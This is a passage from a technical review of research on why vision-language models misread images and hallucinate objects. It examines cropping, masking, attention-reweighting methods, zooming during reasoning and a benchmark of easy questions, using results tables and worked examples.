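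Masking the background corrected roughly a quarter to a third of the errors, and some of those corrections were due to chance. Enlarging pixels the model had already received corrected about two-thirds or more.

The second row tests the attention explanation most directly. After the deletion, all the language model's attention on the image has to go to the region that was kept. Yet this corrected only 7 to 11 percentage points more errors than keeping a random region did. Redirecting attention within the language model would therefore probably not have been enough to correct most of these errors.

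The test has limits. The encoder had already mixed some background into the region's tokens, and a region in V\* typically had only four tokens at the lowest resolution, which is an unusual input for the model. The deletion may also have removed useful context. The researchers selected errors that zooming in corrects, so the sample favours errors that involve fine detail.

The success of enlargement doesn't rule out a role for attention either. Suppose an image has 256 visual tokens, and before the softmax, the nine that cover the kite each have an attention score of 2 while the rest each have a score of 1. The kite gets 9% of the attention on the image. If an enlarged crop adds 256 more tokens with a score of 2, the kite's share rises to 74%, even though no score has changed. Repeating the kite's original tokens 28 times would show how much of the benefit comes from this larger share and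 how much from better encoding. The experiment in the first row of the table repeats them only once.

The share of errors due to each cause also depends on the resolution of the original input. When the model first received a seventeenth of the pixels, between 23% and 50% of the errors could be corrected only with new pixels, depending on the benchmark. With a quarter of the pixels, this fell to between 12% and 23%. Near full resolution, masking the background or reusing existing tokens corrected most of the errors on V\*. The zoom study suggests that this reconciles *HiDe* with research that attributes errors to missing detail, since *HiDe* describes what happens near full resolution. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) similarly finds that models tend to answer from the full image when it is detailed enough and make little use of the crop.

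These results can roughly substitute for CARVE's missing ablation. Ge, Liu and colleagues tested CARVE with Qwen2.5-VL on images of 448 by 448 pixels, about a quarter of the pixels in a typical TextVQA image. At that resolution, zooming corrected 89 of the 7B model's TextVQA errors in the zoom study. Removing the context or reusing existing tokens was enough to correct 39% of them, while 37% required enlargement and 24% required new pixels. If CARVE's 6.9-point gain on TextVQA divided in the same way, less than 3 points would come from removing noise.

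On V\*, resolution probably matters even more. The average photograph measures 2,246 by 1,582 pixels, so shrinking it to 448 by 448 discards about 94% of the pixels. CARVE brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to 59.7%, while the two Qwen models in the zoom study scored between 79% and 84% on full-resolution images without a crop or a mask. The scoring rules differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 20 points.

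The zoom study used annotated boxes, so its models did not have to find the target. When the researchers asked the models for a box at the lowest resolution, it covered the centre of the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. These boxes are not attention maps, but the result still weakens the general claim that models can locate the relevant part of an image.

### Removing the evidence instead

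The experiments so far keep the evidence and remove the rest. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, did the opposite. They took POPE questions about objects that were in the photograph, so the correct answer was "yes". They blacked out the object's exact outline or the whole box around it, or used an image generator to swap it for something unrelated. Models still often answered "yes":

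| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |

The second column overstates the problem, because a black shape with the outline of a dog is still good evidence of a dog. Blacking out the whole box hides the outline, but the object could still be behind it. Swapping is the cleanest test, because the correct answer becomes "no" unless the photograph has a second object of the same kind.

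We estimate from the models' overall accuracy that they wrongly say "yes" to about 1% to 9% of ordinary POPE questions about absent objects. After a swap, the rate was 27% to 63%. A likely reason is that the rest of the scene still suggests the original object, as a baseball player suggests a glove. Leftover objects or imperfect edits could account for some of the difference.

Deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens lowered POPE accuracy by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. This is weak evidence that the models ignore the image, because an object that covers 20 tokens has only a 0.3% chance of losing all of them. A four-token object, like many in V\*, would vanish about a third of the time. Without any image, POPE accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%, so the models clearly do use the image. But when Lan and colleagues removed the image and added "unknown" as an option, six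 of the seven models never chose that option.

A correct answer on POPE is therefore weak evidence that a model used the object in question. A gain of two or three points is even weaker evidence that a method improved grounding, since better guesses from the scene could also produce it. A stricter test would ask about both the original and the swapped image and give credit only if the model answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. LLaVA-1.5-7B could pass at most 37% of such pairs, although its accuracy on ordinary POPE questions is 94%.

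Support for the right answer can also weaken without changing accuracy. When Lan and colleagues removed an object, the models' preference for "yes" over "no" weakened, but the answer often stayed the same. Reporting this preference alongside accuracy would show when a model relies partly on the evidence.

### When the background is evidence

Masking relies on the relevant region being small and compact. Ge, Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the model must judge which of two marked points is closer to the camera. CARVE kept both points but removed the ground between them, which showed their relative depth. The model then answered wrongly.

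ViCrop selects only one region, and Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found that it helped little with counting and with questions about relations between objects. *HiDe* applied ViCrop to InternVL3-8B and found that accuracy on V\* rose from 81.7% to 88.7% for attributes but fell from 78.9% to 75.0% for spatial relations, a drop of only three questions. Accuracy fell further, from 59.8% to 54.8%, on questions that compare several objects in very large images. ViCrop keeps the full image in the input, so having the context available does not always prevent such losses.

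A crop can be in the right place but too tight. On questions about relative position, *Look Where It Counts* reports 72.4% accuracy with crops around the annotated boxes and 80.3% with its own method's crops, which kept more of the surroundings.

*HiDe* avoids some of this damage by keeping several regions and removing the empty rows and columns between them, so an object on the left stays on the left. Accuracy on V\*'s spatial questions rose from 78.9% to 90.8%. But the distances between objects shrink, so the method would be poorly suited to judging which of two people is closer to a car.

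Dimming the background is less drastic than removing it, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that too much dimming also lowers accuracy. CARVE can avoid the harm by keeping the whole image, but then it has no effect. To benefit from masking without losing accuracy, a system would first need to recognise which questions depend on the whole scene.

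## Does changing the attention weights correct the answer?

Cropping or masking an image changes both what the encoder receives and where the language model attends. To keep the encoder's input fixed, researchers can instead change the attention weights, or the scores they are computed from, while the model answers. Several such methods reduce hallucination substantially without training, but many also raise attention to the whole image, change how often the model answers "yes", or make its captions more cautious.

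### Boosting the whole image

The best-known early method is PAI, introduced in *Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024). *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes its two steps. PAI first multiplies the attention scores of all visual tokens by 1.5 before softmax. It then adjusts the word scores so that the output differs enough from what the model would produce without the image.

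Multiplying a negative score by 1.5 would lower it, so the first step presumably adds half of each score's absolute value. Negative scores are common. Jana and colleagues found that the average score of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B was below −5 in most of the middle and late layers they examined.

The boost is applied without identifying the relevant region, so it can reduce that region's share of the attention. If the patch with a kite has a score of −4 and three background patches each have a score of −6, the kite gets 71% of the attention on the image. After the boost, the scores are −2 and −3, so the image gets more attention in total, but the kite's share of it falls to 48%. When scores are positive, the highest-scoring patches gain most, and these may include attention sinks or an object that resembles the kite.

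Tests of PAI on LLaVA-1.5-7B disagree widely. *Tell Model Where to Look* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that PAI lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 52.2% to 30.8%. The attention boost alone lowered it to 33.6%, so PAI's second step added little. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 53.0% to 24.2%, while Jana and colleagues report a drop from 47.8% to only 44.3%. Caption length limits don't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues also got 24.2% with a limit of 128 tokens, slightly below the 140 that Jana and colleagues allowed.

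On the adversarial version of POPE, Jana and colleagues found that PAI lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 78.4%. They also report F1, which combines precision (the share of reported objects that are present) with recall (the share of present objects that are reported). The accuracy and F1 scores together imply that the rate of false "yes" answers about absent objects rose from about 8% to 34%. Boosting attention to the whole image apparently made the model more likely to report objects, whether or not they were present. Chan and colleagues used a different implementation of PAI, and accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.7%.

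### Taking weight from attention sinks

Kang and colleagues proposed Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR) after finding that blocking attention sinks barely affected the answers. If the weight on sinks does no useful work, other visual tokens might make better use of it. For each text token, in every layer except the last, VAR works as follows:

1. It discards heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention.
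2. For each remaining head, it computes the share of the image's attention that goes to tokens other than sinks. It selects heads where this share is at least 0.5 for hallucination benchmarks. The threshold is 0.8 for general questions and 0.9 for tests of visual detail.
3. In the selected heads, it takes 60% of the weight from every sink, including text sinks such as the start-of-text token.
4. It gives this weight to the visual tokens that are not sinks, in proportion to the weight they already have.

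If $S$ is the set of sinks and $N$ the set of other visual tokens, the new weight of a token $j$ in $N$ is

$$\alpha'_j = \alpha_j\left(1 + \frac{0.6\sum_{k \in S}\alpha_k}{\sum_{k \in N}\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose a head gives 0.30 of its attention to the start-of-text token, 0.10 to a visual sink, 0.04 to a kite, 0.16 to the rest of the image and 0.40 to the remaining text. Two-thirds of its attention to the image goes to tokens that are not sinks, so VAR selects this head for a hallucination benchmark. VAR moves 0.24 from the start-of-text token and the visual sink, which raises the kite to 0.088 and the rest of the image to 0.352, both by a factor of 2.2. This corrects a lack of attention to the image, but a head that gave more attention to a tree than to the kite still does so.

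The gains on hallucination benchmarks were mostly small. MMHal-Bench, in the last column, has 96 open-ended questions:

| Model | Captions with an invented object | POPE accuracy | Hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0% → 43.2% | 84.8% → 85.9% | 51.0% → 45.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6% → 17.3% | 85.5% → 86.6% | 44.3% → 42.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5% → 30.1% | 87.5% → 88.2% | 44.1% → 43.5% |
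| InternVL2-8B | 32.4% → 31.8% | 87.8% → 88.6% | 43.9% → 42.7% |

In ablations on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues found that the model could no longer produce usable answers when they redistributed weight from attention sinks in every head. POPE accuracy fell to 70.0% when they gave the weight only to text tokens and rose to 85.3% when they divided it between image and text tokens. Taking weight from sinks therefore doesn't help by itself, and the result depends on which tokens receive it.

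It is less clear that attention should be taken from sinks. In *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) retested VAR on the adversarial version of POPE and found that it raised F1 only from 73.54 to 73.59. Their own method, VisFlow, multiplies the attention on visual sinks by 20 for POPE but by 0.4 for captions. It also boosts other visual tokens that receive a lot of attention within the image, and reduces attention to the system prompt and nearby text. With VisFlow, F1 on the same questions rose to 84.35. If sinks had been distracting the model, multiplying the attention on them by 20 should have hurt its performance.

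### Choosing a region

Vision-guided attention, the method of Zhao and colleagues, tries to find the relevant region first. It applies the logit lens to every visual token and reads off the probability of the object named in the question. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives a map $G$ over the image. The method then adds this map to the attention weights, in layers 2 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B:

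$$\hat\alpha_j = \alpha_j + \beta G_j$$

For POPE, $\beta$ is 0.25. If a head gives the kite a weight of 0.02 and the map places 60% of its total on the kite, the kite's new weight is 0.17. The method adds visual information without taking any weight from the text, so the weights now sum to more than 1. Heads that already focus on the image get a smaller addition.

Because a request for a caption names no object, the map starts with the visual tokens that the logit lens decodes most clearly, then shifts away from regions the caption has already described.

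| Model | POPE, random | POPE, popular | POPE, adversarial | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.1% → 89.3% | 79.4% → 83.5% | 71.9% → 77.0% | 52.2% → 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.4% → 89.9% | 85.5% → 86.6% | 82.3% → 83.1% | 34.2% → 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.9% → 91.1% | 87.9% → 88.1% | 84.8% → 84.9% | 39.2% → 35.4% |

The POPE figures are averages over three photograph collections. The largest gains went to the oldest model, which had the most room to improve.

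Zhao and colleagues also tried spreading the addition evenly over the image and placing it on the object's annotated outline. For questions about objects that were present, accuracy rose as the guidance became more precise, which is good evidence that location matters. But when the method's map barely overlapped the object, the model still answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 87.1% when the addition was spread evenly. The researchers suggest that nearby tokens had absorbed information about the object.

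The gain on questions about absent objects has a different source. For these questions, the map tended to give more weight to plain background, which the researchers think made it easier for the model to answer "no". This is useful, but it hardly counts as redirecting attention to the evidence, since those patches show very little.

For captions, the starting region made almost no difference. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the initial map $G$ with $1 - G$, which should favour the least informative patches, 30.6% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 29.8% for the normal method and 52.2% without intervention. However, the reversed map is nearly flat. With 576 visual tokens, an average token has a value of 0.002 in $G$ and a token with ten times the average has 0.017, so their reversed values are 0.998 and 0.983. The experiment therefore shows that an almost even boost,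 followed by the usual movement away from described regions, achieved 96% of the normal method's improvement.

The region-aware recalibration of Xu and colleagues looks for agreement between heads instead. It changes the score $s_{h,j}$ that head $h$ gives visual token $j$ as follows:

$$s'_{h,j} = s_{h,j} + a_j\,m_j\,w_{h,j}$$

Here $m_j$, the consensus, is the median of the token's absolute scores across the layer's heads. The strength $a_j$ ranges from roughly 0.25 to 0.8 and is highest where the heads' scores differ most. The factor $w_{h,j}$ ranges from 0 to 1 and grows with the difference between this head and the consensus.

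The added term, like the absolute values in AFIP, can only raise the scores of visual tokens. It can also move an outlying head further from the median. If the median score for a background patch is 2 and one head gives it 6, a strength of 0.8 and a factor of 1 raise that head's score to 7.6.

Even so, the method lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an invented object from 53.0% to 20.4%, while caption F1 barely changed (from 76.7 to 76.4). Average F1 on POPE rose from 79.7 to 86.7.

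Most of the 33-point reduction in the first result can be achieved by shortening captions. When Xu and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens, the unmodified model's hallucination rate fell to 23.8%, and its F1 fell by about two points, to 74.7. At the same limit, the method lowered the rate by a further 8 points, to 15.4%, so it does more than shorten captions.

One of their ablations is evidence against visual noise as the main cause. They added a penalty on background patches, which should have helped if the background was distracting the model. Instead, the hallucination rate rose from 20.4% to between 31.6% and 41.4%, depending on the strength of the penalty. F1 also rose, to as much as 78.4, so the captions probably mentioned more objects, both real and invented.

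### System prompt, image or question?

PAI and its successors are based on the assumption that too little attention to the image causes hallucination. Chan and colleagues tested this assumption on false "yes" answers. They divided LLaVA-1.5-7B's input into the system part (everything before the image, including the start-of-text token), the image, and the text of the question. Then, in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they moved all the attention weight from one part to another.

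HallusionBench consists of 951 yes/no questions about illusions, charts and other images. The correct answer is "yes" for 42% of them, but the unmodified model said "yes" to 90%:

| Change | Accuracy | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 89.8% |
| PAI | 45.6% | 90.2% |
| Remove the system part's weight without moving it | 45.7% | 89.3% |
| Move weight from text to image | 47.2% | 83.4% |
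| Move weight from system to image | 51.5% | 65.8% |
| Move weight from system to image and text | 53.3% | 59.6% |
| Move weight from system to text | 58.0% | 39.1% |

Moving attention weight to the question helped more than moving it to the image, and the same was true on four other benchmarks. This is strong evidence against the idea that this model answers "yes" mainly because it attends too little to the image.

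Simple removal would be expected to fail if much of the system part's weight is on a sink. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for the system, 0.2 for the image and 0.1 for the text. Setting the system weight to zero changes little if the system part's value vectors are small. Redistributing that weight in proportion to the other two raises the image weight to 0.67 and the text weight to 0.33, which more than triples their contributions.

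Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to the system part makes the model rely on coarse impressions, and that moving that attention elsewhere lets the model use finer detail. A simpler explanation is that the intervention makes the model less likely to answer "yes". A model that answered "no" to every question on HallusionBench would score 57.8%, almost the same as the best result in the table.

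NaturalBench is a better check because exactly half of its correct answers are "yes". Moving attention weight from the system part to both image and text raised accuracy there from 60.2% to 66.0%, while "yes" answers fell from 86% to 67%. These figures imply that the unmodified model answered "yes" to 96% of the questions where that was correct and 75% of those where it was wrong, compared with 83% and 51% after the change. If the unmodified model's scores for "yes" follow bell curves of equal width for the two groups, raising the score needed for a "yes" answer until 67% of answers were "yes" would have given about 68% accuracy. The gain therefore doesn't require any better use of the image.

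The exceptions fit this explanation too. On MME, the model already said "yes" too rarely, and the same intervention lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 72.8%. It raised accuracy on the adversarial version of POPE, where the model said "yes" too often, but lowered it on the random version. When NaturalBench questions asked for a choice between A and B instead of yes or no, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

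The result may also be specific to this model. The same intervention gave no consistent gain in LLaVA-1.5-13B and changed Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy very little.

### Intervening only when grounding is weak

A correction applied at every step can introduce errors into output that was already right. In one example from Jana and colleagues, the unmodified model correctly described people flying kites in a park, but with PAI it added a giraffe statue and a boat.

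Their method, BRACS, acts only when the average score of the visual tokens, $\bar s$, falls below a threshold $\tau$. It then adds the smallest change to the current token's internal vector that brings the average back to the threshold:

$$\theta = \frac{\max(\tau - \bar s,\,0)}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the average score rises fastest. The threshold for LLaVA-1.5-7B is −5, so the method does not correct a score of −4. A score of −7 gets four times the correction of a score of −5.5 in the same layer. The edit changes the model's internal vector, which in turn changes the attention weights.

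With ordinary decoding, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 47.8% to 40.0%, while recall fell only from 78.9% to 77.3%. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the share fell from 46.6% to 40.8% and recall rose. These reductions are smaller than those from other methods, but they are harder to attribute to captions that mention fewer objects.

The POPE results are less convincing. BRACS raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's overall accuracy from 85.1% to 86.6%. On the adversarial version, which the researchers also used to choose the settings, accuracy rose from 83.57% to 83.67%, or three questions out of 3,000. F1 on that version rose by one point, but the two measures together imply that the model found more of the objects that were present (80% instead of 75%) and also hallucinated more in the strict sense, reporting 13% of absent objects as present instead of 8%.

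BRACS is also less selective than its design suggests. On 500 of these questions, it intervened in an average of 13.5 of the 16 layers where it could act. Jana and colleagues acknowledge that BRACS doesn't control which part of the image the model attends to, and one caption generated with BRACS put a computer mouse on the wrong side of a keyboard.

HALMES, by Hu and colleagues, uses the attention weights, without changing them, to decide when to apply contrastive decoding. This method takes the model's word scores and subtracts the scores from a less reliable version of its prediction. A small trained network monitors attention over recent words and turns the correction on when it detects a risk of hallucination.

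The researchers tested HALMES with five contrastive methods. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 33.6% of captions contained an invented object under ordinary sampling. Applying the five methods at every step raised this rate to an average of 35.7%, while applying them only when HALMES triggered lowered it to 30.6%. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rate was 43.2% under ordinary sampling, 41.5% with the methods applied at every step, and 37.3% with them applied only when HALMES triggered. Results were mixed on AMBER, where HALMES made two of the five methods worse for Qwen3-VL-8B.

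HALMES triggered at about 70% of steps, so the benefit might have come from intervening less often. Hu and colleagues checked this on 100 other photographs by applying the correction at 70% of steps, either at random or in a regular cycle. The average rates were 36.9% with random timing and 36.5% with the regular cycle, compared with 36.4% for constant correction and 32.4% for HALMES. The sample is small, but this control isolates the effect of timing well and supports the claim that attention carries useful information about when an error is likely.

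### What a successful correction proves

To show that attention to a particular region corrects an answer, a study should also give the same boost to a random region of the same size. None of these correction studies reports doing so. The closest test is the use of even and reversed maps in vision-guided attention, and its results suggest that, for captions, most of the benefit has little to do with the initial choice of region. Tang and colleagues ran a random control for heads rather than regions. Disabling four heads that attend strongly to the image raised the share of captions with an invented object from 20% to 46%, while disabling random heads left it at 20%. This result, like that of the similar test in *Look at Where You Think*, shows only that the model depends on certain heads.

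On yes/no questions, a model with changed attention weights should be compared with the unmodified model, with its threshold for "yes" adjusted so that both give the same number of "yes" answers. This adjustment is needed because the unmodified model's bias varies between studies, even on the same questions. On the adversarial version of POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 58% of questions in the tests by Chan and colleagues, but the results of Jana and colleagues imply only about 42%. A method that makes "yes" less likely would look helpful in the first setting and harmful in the second.

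Caption results can depend on the intervention strength, $\beta$. On a separate validation set, Zhao and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.25 lowered the share of captions with an invented object from about 43% to 12%, but also lowered F1 from 76.8 to 69.1. They chose 0.2 as a compromise. Comparing methods at equal recall and similar caption length would help distinguish better vision from a tendency to name fewer objects.

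The distractor knockouts by Huynh and colleagues come closer to testing the attention explanation, because the researchers knew which images were irrelevant and counted both the wrong answers that became right and the right answers that became wrong. Within one photograph, a researcher could run the random-region comparison on cases where a model calls a blue kite red, and count how many answers change to "blue". Zhao and colleagues' test with annotated outlines used part of this design, but it covered only objects that were present, so the errors it corrected were failures to report a visible object rather than hallucinations.

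## Do longer reasoning, zooming and stronger models remove the problem?

The experiments on attention mostly use small models that answer immediately from one view of the image. Many current systems write out their reasoning first, and some enlarge parts of the image as they reason. Either step could help a model that first attended to the wrong place, but the evidence that either does so reliably is weak.

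### Attention before and during reasoning

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, argue that reasoning makes attention worse. They asked seven models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, 1,450 TextVQA questions with three prompts. The first asked for the answer only, the second asked for reasoning first, and the third told the model to focus on the parts of the image related to the question before thinking. For each head, the researchers compared the average weight in the relevant region $B$ with the average over all visual tokens $V$:

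$$\Gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\alpha_i}{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V}\alpha_j}$$

If a word covers 10 of 1,000 visual tokens and receives 3% of the attention on the image, the ratio is 3. The researchers averaged the ratio over the heads in each layer, so a head that barely attends to the image counts as much as one that attends almost entirely to it.

The ratio and accuracy were both lower with the reasoning prompt than with the direct prompt. The region-guided prompt produced the highest ratio and improved accuracy.

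Peng and colleagues measured attention at what they call the final question token. But their prompts put the question before the instruction, and a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so attention at the end of the question would be the same under all three prompts. Because the measured attention differed, the token must come after the instruction, just before the model starts to write. At that point, the model is about to answer under the direct prompt, but under the reasoning prompt it is about to begin its reasoning and may attend to the relevant word later. The region-guided prompt also asks the model to think and still had the highest ratio, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A measurement at this one point can't show how attention changes as the reasoning grows longer.

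The ratio was also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues found similar attention for both on the same dataset, but they divided each attention map by the map for a generic instruction, which may explain the apparent contradiction. Bold, high-contrast text is easy to read and may attract attention under any instruction. If so, it would raise the ratio for right answers in the newer study, but the division in the older study would cancel much of this effect.

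*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that as Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking generated its reasoning, it gave more attention to that reasoning and less to the image. Some of this shift is expected because attention spreads over more text as the response grows, and the total attention to the image doesn't show whether the remaining attention stayed on the relevant region.

A second experiment in the same study, more directly relevant to hallucination, used images that lacked information critical to a mathematics problem. Reasoning models re-examined these images and their own steps more often, but they still had limited ability to decline to answer. Bae and colleagues found that distractors can also lower accuracy without making the reasoning longer.

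*Mind's Eye* (2026) measured attention to the answer options in visual puzzles while models wrote their reasoning. Models tended to be more accurate when they attended more to the correct option, but even on the quarter of items with the most such attention, they remained well below human accuracy, which was above 80%. When models chose a wrong option, they had not attended to it significantly more than to the correct one. We would expect a difference if misdirected attention had caused these errors, though the test could have missed a small one.

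### Boosting the relevant region during reasoning

Peng and colleagues also tried to correct the attention. Their method, VRGA, selects heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate that attention, then averages their maps. It subtracts a second map, taken from early-layer heads that attend weakly and diffusely to the image, which should remove some attention sinks. While the model writes its response, VRGA multiplies the selected heads' weights on the highest-scoring visual tokens and rescales the result.

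Blocking the selected heads' attention to the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on TextVQA from 87.6% to 24.3%, while blocking random heads lowered it to 83.4%. Like earlier tests of this kind, the experiment shows only that the model depends on these heads.

The researchers' account of the heads has a problem. In five models, heads that gave the image more attention usually spread it more widely, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between attention to the image and attention entropy. The fitted lines also pass almost through the origin. We would expect this if the researchers had not rescaled the weights before computing entropy, because entropy would then shrink with the total attention on the image. Their formula does include the rescaling, so the pattern needs another explanation if the code follows the formula.

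VRGA had the following effect on two benchmarks that test for hallucination:

| Model | HaloQuest accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 53.8% → 54.5% | 55.1% → 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.9% → 59.0% | 53.4% → 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7% → 74.0% | 54.2% → 55.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.2% → 68.1% | 68.6% → 69.4% |

Only one of the eight changes is large. That change seems robust to the method's settings, since accuracy stayed between 71.1% and 73.8% across 15 combinations of boost strength and region size. On HaloQuest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy hardly changed, but its responses were rated by a grading model as having much less irrelevant content.

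Many HaloQuest questions assume something the image does not show, so they have no relevant region to boost. On HallusionBench, a gain of one or two points could come from fewer "yes" answers, and Peng and colleagues do not report how often the models said "yes". They also do not compare VRGA with boosting a random region or with asking for a direct answer.

*CounterCount* (2026) used annotated regions instead of the model's own map. Its images show objects with unusual counts, so a model that answers with the usual count is wrong. Models gave the relevant regions less attention when they answered wrongly, and increasing attention to those regions raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open-weight models. This is better evidence that misdirected attention causes some errors, but the small gain suggests that most errors have other causes or need a different correction.

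Other results also give little reason to expect reasoning to solve the problem. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, a method that organises reasoning around objects and their relations lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's HaloQuest accuracy from 53.8% to 29.3%. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The reasoning version did slightly better on questions that required direct observation (58.4% against 56.4%), but slightly worse across all five question types (40.7% against 42.7%).

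### Models that zoom

A model zooms while it reasons by writing a request for part of the image, typically as coordinates. A program crops and enlarges that part and adds its visual tokens to the input, and the model continues reasoning. DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner learned to do this in training. Other systems leave the model unchanged and use a separate procedure to choose the crop.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LookWise*, describe a procedure of the second kind, which decides both when and where to zoom:

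1. The model answers from the full image, and LookWise averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
2. If this confidence is above a threshold, LookWise keeps the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model names the objects that the question is about.
4. LookWise asks where those objects are and records the attention from their names to the image.
5. It slides windows of several sizes over this map and picks the one that stands out most from its surroundings.
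6. The model answers again from the full image and the crop.

The table compares it with two other methods on V\*. ViCrop always crops, using attention for the whole question. ZoomEye searches the photograph piece by piece without using an attention map.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No crop | 48.7% | 75.9% |
| ViCrop | 56.0% | 75.9% |
| LookWise | 62.8% | 86.4% |
| ZoomEye | 83.3% | 89.0% |

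ViCrop did not improve Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score overall, while LookWise raised it by more than ten points. Both methods enlarge part of the image, so much of the difference probably comes from which part they enlarge. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the question was about a child, but attention was highest on an adult who dominated the scene. The example fits the attention explanation well, but it shows where an attention map led a cropping method, not why the model's original answer was wrong.

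A simpler explanation for ZoomEye's large lead with LLaVA-1.5 is that LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every photograph so much that a small object may leave too little detail for the model to attend to. However, LookWise ran about four times as fast as ZoomEye on photographs about 8,000 pixels wide.

Zooming can also mislead a model, even when the crop shows the right region. One model was asked what is prohibited when driving on the street, and it correctly answered "speeding" from the full image. When it also received a crop of a sign that read "SLOW DOWN", it answered "slow down". The added emphasis on the sign seems to have made the model copy the text instead of working out what it implied.

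It is unclear how often such harm occurs. LookWise, which zooms only when the model's confidence is low, raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy from 72.0% with constant zooming to 73.1% on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need general knowledge. That result used a threshold tuned for the task. With a fixed threshold, accuracy was 72.05%, almost the same as with constant zooming. On V\*, selective zooming corrected only one more answer. Its clearer benefit is speed on easy questions, since LookWise cropped the image for only about a third of A-OKVQA questions.

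Shen and colleagues also argue that low confidence indicates when a model needs a closer view, because cropping raised confidence mainly where it had been low. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, since a confidence of 0.98 can rise by only 0.02. A better test would be whether low confidence predicts that cropping will correct a wrong answer.

Training a model to zoom has not clearly worked better than these procedures. Shen and colleagues quote a score of 84.8% on V\* for Pixel Reasoner, slightly below LookWise. The strongest systems still make errors when they have image tools. In Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), models could inspect drawings, schematics and scans for up to 250 turns before producing a report or spreadsheet. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, meeting 57% of the harder grading criteria by weight. The benchmark combines vision with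 research and writing, so it doesn't show how many failures began with a misread image.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a benchmark of questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that counts a family only if the model answers all four versions correctly in all four attempts.

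That standard is demanding because one mistake in 16 answers fails the family. If each answer were independently 97% likely to be right, a model would pass only about 61% of families. The actual pass rate is much higher because mistakes cluster in certain families. The top models still solved every family when given up to four attempts, so their failures usually come from inconsistency rather than complete inability.

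With the same image and prompt, a model's attention is essentially the same in every run until it writes its first word, so initial attention can't by itself explain why one run succeeds and another fails. But initial attention could still leave the right answer with such weak support that random choices of words decide the outcome.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the main types as misjudged position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Since 316 of the prompts include an image, image prompts averaged at least about twice as many errors as text-only prompts. Extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. We would expect this if the visual tokens lack the needed detail or if reasoning fails to return attention to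 the right part of the image.

The exam's published examples do not isolate clutter or distraction. One asks how many mugs in the foreground have no steam. The steaming mugs act somewhat like distractors, but the test includes no matching picture without them. The four versions in a family change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), so comparing them would not show the effect of clutter alone. Google also keeps 432 of the prompts private, so outsiders cannot sort most of the errors by how crowded the image is.

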